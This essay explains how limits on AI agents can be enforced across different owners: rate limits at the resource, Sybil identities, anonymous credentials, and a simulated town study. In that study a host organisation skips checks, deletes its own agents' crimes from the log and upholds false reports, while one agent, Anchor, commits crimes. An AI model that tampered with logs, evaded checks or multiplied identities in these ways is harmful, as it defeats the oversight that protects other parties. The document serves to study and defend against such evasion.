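The party that controls access to a resource can enforce limits on agents it doesn't own. To do this well, it has to know which agents share an owner, and the agents' owners need a way to check that it applies the limits honestly.

Other companies can't rely on an agent's owner to enforce limits on it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues give the example of safeagents, an open-source program that checks an agent's tool calls and blocks the unsafe ones. It protects the owner from the agent, but the owner can turn it off at any time. Its log also stays with the owner, so other companies can't tell whether it is running.

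### Why restraint can lose

Suppose the lamp shop and a rival book deliveries with the same carrier, which releases 100 slots each morning and fills them in the order that requests arrive. If each shop limits its agent to 10 requests a minute, each gets about 50 slots. If the rival raises its limit to 40, it gets about 80 and leaves the lamp shop about 20. The lamp shop can recover its share by raising its own limit to 40, but the carrier then has to handle four times as many requests a minute as it did at the start.

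The carrier can end this race by accepting no more than 10 requests a minute from each shop, but it might lose customers to a carrier without strict limits. Donnat argues in *Governing AI Economic Agency* that companies have an incentive to give their agents more autonomy, and that the institutions that grant access are under similar pressure to relax their conditions. These pressures can lead to a level of risk that nobody chose.

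### Three settings

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Setting | Who can set a limit | Where the check can sit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One owner | The owner, for every agent | The harness, the sandbox or the resource |
| Several owners under agreed rules | The members together, or a platform that sets the terms | The shared platform, or each member's own systems |
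| Open environment | Each owner for its own agents, and each service for its own resources | The owner's systems and the service's point of entry |

A shop can misjudge whether it governs every agent in its refund system. It may own all the agents it deployed there, but once a customer sends an AI assistant to the refund chat, the system includes an agent that the shop doesn't govern.

When several owners agree on rules, they can write them into a contract or build them into shared infrastructure. A contract might require each owner to cap its agents' use, but each owner still enforces its own cap, and the others can only seek a remedy after a breach. Shared infrastructure can refuse an excess request before it takes effect.

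In an open environment, an owner can give its agent a narrow job with few tools, or adopt voluntary standards and look for other agents that follow them. Reid and colleagues call the second approach polycentric governance because several independent authorities operate in the same domain. The standards don't bind agents whose owners haven't adopted them.

### Limits at the resource

Even on the open internet, the operator of each website or payment service can refuse requests to it. This check works even if the agent's owner is the attacker, as long as there is no other way to reach the resource.

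Some services can already distinguish agents from people. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks involved can recognise that an agent made the purchase, so a bank could in principle set a lower limit for agents than for the cardholder.

Donnat proposes giving agents access based on their verified properties. A bank might, for example, open accounts only for agents with a known owner and a spending cap. As with tool permissions, kinds of access can be riskier in combination. An agent with a bank account is more worrying if it can also earn its own money and buy computing power. Different institutions usually control each kind of access, so each may approve its part without seeing the combination. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment.

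A service also needs a reason to enforce limits. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that platforms use caps or priority queues if the agents of wealthy users monopolise scarce goods such as appointment slots. A platform that earns the same fee whoever gets the appointment may have little incentive to do so.

### One owner with many agents

A limit on each agent does little to restrict an owner who can register any number of agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no real safeguards against one person running many agents, according to Fortune (2026). With a limit of 10 posts an hour for each agent, an owner with 88 agents could still have made 880 posts an hour.

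Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Let *q* be the quota for each account, *v* the value of one unit and *c* the cost of another account. Registering another account pays whenever

*qv* > *c*.

If a translation service gives each account 100 free credits a month, worth 5 cents each, a new account is worth $5 a month. An attacker can easily profit from opening new accounts if each requires only a new email address, but not if each requires a $10 monthly subscription. Mozilla (2026) similarly argues that rate limits in general work only if they depend on something an attacker can't cheaply replicate.

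A cap on total use still protects a shared stock such as the lake, but an owner can use extra identities to take an unfair share. Suppose five owners with one agent each divide 50 units of fish equally among their agents. If one owner registers five more agents, that owner's share rises from 10 units to 30, and the others get 5 each.

Reid and colleagues recommend tying every agent to an accountable owner with a verified identity. The owner would prove its identity once and receive a main credential, and each of its agents would carry a credential linked to that one. A service could then check the combined use of all the owner's agents against a single quota.

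Verifying people is hard at scale. Businesses can also create subsidiaries, so the rules have to define when two companies count as one owner.

### Counting use without identifying people

If agents attached their owner's verified identity to every request, websites could combine their records of what that person's agents read and buy. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) calls it an unacceptable privacy risk to identify individual users of AI platforms to websites. If websites can identify only the platform, however, they can't block its abusive users without blocking its honest ones too.

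Anonymous tokens can limit each user's agents without revealing who the user is. The user logs in to the AI platform, which might allow 100 tokens an hour. For each token, the user's software generates a random number and disguises it, and an issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. When an agent spends the token, the website checks the signature and checks that it hasn't received the number before. The website can't connect the token to the login, but the user's agents can spend only 100 tokens between them.

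A website can't cancel a misbehaving user's remaining tokens. Cloudflare describes a newer kind of credential that contains a hidden counter. At each visit, the website confirms that the counter is above zero, lowers it and returns a fresh credential, without learning the exact count. The website can cut the user off by not returning a fresh credential. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft, describes another system for limiting web agents without tying a request to a specific sender.

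Mozilla has sketched a version for the whole web, in which any organisation that knows a person has something scarce, such as a paid subscription, could vouch for them. An agent could carry its user's credential, so the user would remain accountable for the agent. A person with a phone number, a subscription and an old email account might still collect several allowances. The system would make extra allowances harder to get, but it would not strictly count use by owner.

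People can also lose access because they lack the right kind of proof. Apple's tokens require a device whose manufacturer controls what software it accepts. Mozilla warns that if such tokens spread, using the web could depend on owning expensive hardware from a few companies. Mozilla's own design would accept many kinds of proof and fall back on CAPTCHAs or ordinary accounts for people who have none. To protect privacy, the design hides which proof a newcomer used, so a website has to give all newcomers the same starting allowance. In practice, the weakest accepted proof determines how large that allowance can be.

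### When the host cheats

Counting by owner gives a lot of power to whoever does the counting. In their first three studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues had one honest program check every action in the simulated town. In Study 4, they divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation cheat. Organisations A and B had three agents each, and Organisation C had four, including Anchor, which had committed most of the earlier crimes.

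The rules were the same in all four versions of the town. Software blocked the crime tools, and agents could report any crime that got through. In two versions, C was the central host. It ran the only check, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other two, agents' actions were signed entries in a shared record, and each organisation ran its own check. An action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own accepted it. Proof of a crime also had to come from outside the accused agent's organisation.

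In one version of each kind, a script made C cheat by skipping the check for its own agents, deleting their crimes from its log, and filing a false report against a random agent of A or B every four simulated hours. The researchers ran each version five times, for two simulated days each time.

| Version | Crimes | Blocked attempts | False reports upheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | None filed |
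| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, no cheating | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. The cheating host upheld none of the agents' 42 genuine complaints but all 55 false reports, and each false report led to a sanction on an innocent agent.

The shared record prevented this because C had no say over its own agents' actions. Write *ok*ⱼ(*a*) for organisation *j*'s approval of action *a*. If the agent belongs to organisation *i*, the town executes *a* only if

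*ok*ⱼ(*a*) is true for every *j* ≠ *i*.

C's software approved 79 forbidden calls by C's own agents, but its approval didn't count, and A and B refused every call. The false reports failed because the honest organisation that had to confirm each reported crime found no record of it. An honest central host worked just as well as the shared record, but if a host holds the only log, the other organisations can't tell whether it is honest.

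These results follow from the design, and the researchers treated them as checks that the simulation worked. They hypothesized that the agents of A and B would react to a cheating host by giving up on reporting or by striking back. Instead, those agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and attempted about as many attacks on C's agents as under the honest host. No agent proposed removing any of C's agents. But every agent's prompt included the claim that a reported crime "is proven from the record", which was false under the cheating host and may have encouraged the agents to keep reporting.

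### What Study 4 left untested

No organisations colluded in the study. Under its rule for actions, C could commit a crime only if A and B both helped, so one honest checker is enough to stop it. False accusations may be easier. If B lied to support C's accusation against one of A's agents, A's protection would depend on whether anyone had to produce the signed entry.

C also never refused a legitimate action by a competitor, although the rule allowed it to. The same rule also blocks an action when a checker is offline. If each checker is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, an action in a group of three organisations needs two working checkers and gets them 98% of the time. In a group of 50, it needs 49 and gets them only 61% of the time. Requiring approval from only two-thirds of the checkers would keep the system running, but a large enough group of colluding organisations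 could then approve a forbidden action.

The agents had no way to attack the protocol or the program that ran the town, and that program carried out every decision faithfully. In a real marketplace, whoever moves the money would also have to follow the record.

The study didn't test a compromise between the two systems, such as a central host whose log the members can copy and verify. Reid and colleagues suggest that each participant sign the record of its own agents' actions and that the shared log reveal any tampering. That approach might have exposed C's deletions, but it wouldn't have stopped the crimes. It might also be easier to keep private than the shared record, which gives every member a copy of every entry, including any customer data.

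### Who decides, and who can appeal

Owners can use a shared record to enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Suppose the sellers in a marketplace agree that each of their agents may cut prices only once a week. This ordinary-looking rate limit would protect the sellers from competition at their customers' expense. Customers take no part in such an agreement, so a regulator may have to represent them.

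A platform that sets the terms alone has a conflict of interest if it also runs its own agents, as C did. Ostrom found that successful groups let users help change the rules, but voting, like a quota, requires verifying who owns each agent. If each agent had one vote, an owner with 88 agents could outvote 87 owners with one each.

An owner whose agent loses access needs to know the reason, see the evidence and appeal to someone other than the accuser. Appealing to C would not have helped the innocent agents in Study 4. Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements name arbitrators and set standards of evidence in advance, but they note that this process works only at human speed. A shop could lose a week of sales while it waits, so lowering its agent's rate limit during the appeal might be fairer than suspending the agent, unless the alleged harm is severe.

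Anonymous credentials may make appeals harder. If a website stops renewing someone's credential, that person may have to give up their anonymity to show what they did. In Mozilla's design, several websites can share one service that manages their limits, so a mistake on one site could reduce a person's access to all of them.

Lee and colleagues describe independent agents on the open internet as having no shared norms or way to resolve disputes. There is also no widely trusted issuer of agent identities. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by giving them free security certificates. A commercial platform can identify its own agents, but an agent that someone runs on their own computer has no obvious issuer. Identities are also difficult to cancel, because no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check them. Current systems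 instead make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

No one can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. Each operator can halt only its own service. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.

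Until such institutions exist, an owner's main option is to limit how much its own agents can lose. The lamp shop could let its purchasing agent spend up to $200 with an unknown seller, but restrict the agent's larger orders to marketplaces that verify their members and have an independent arbitrator.
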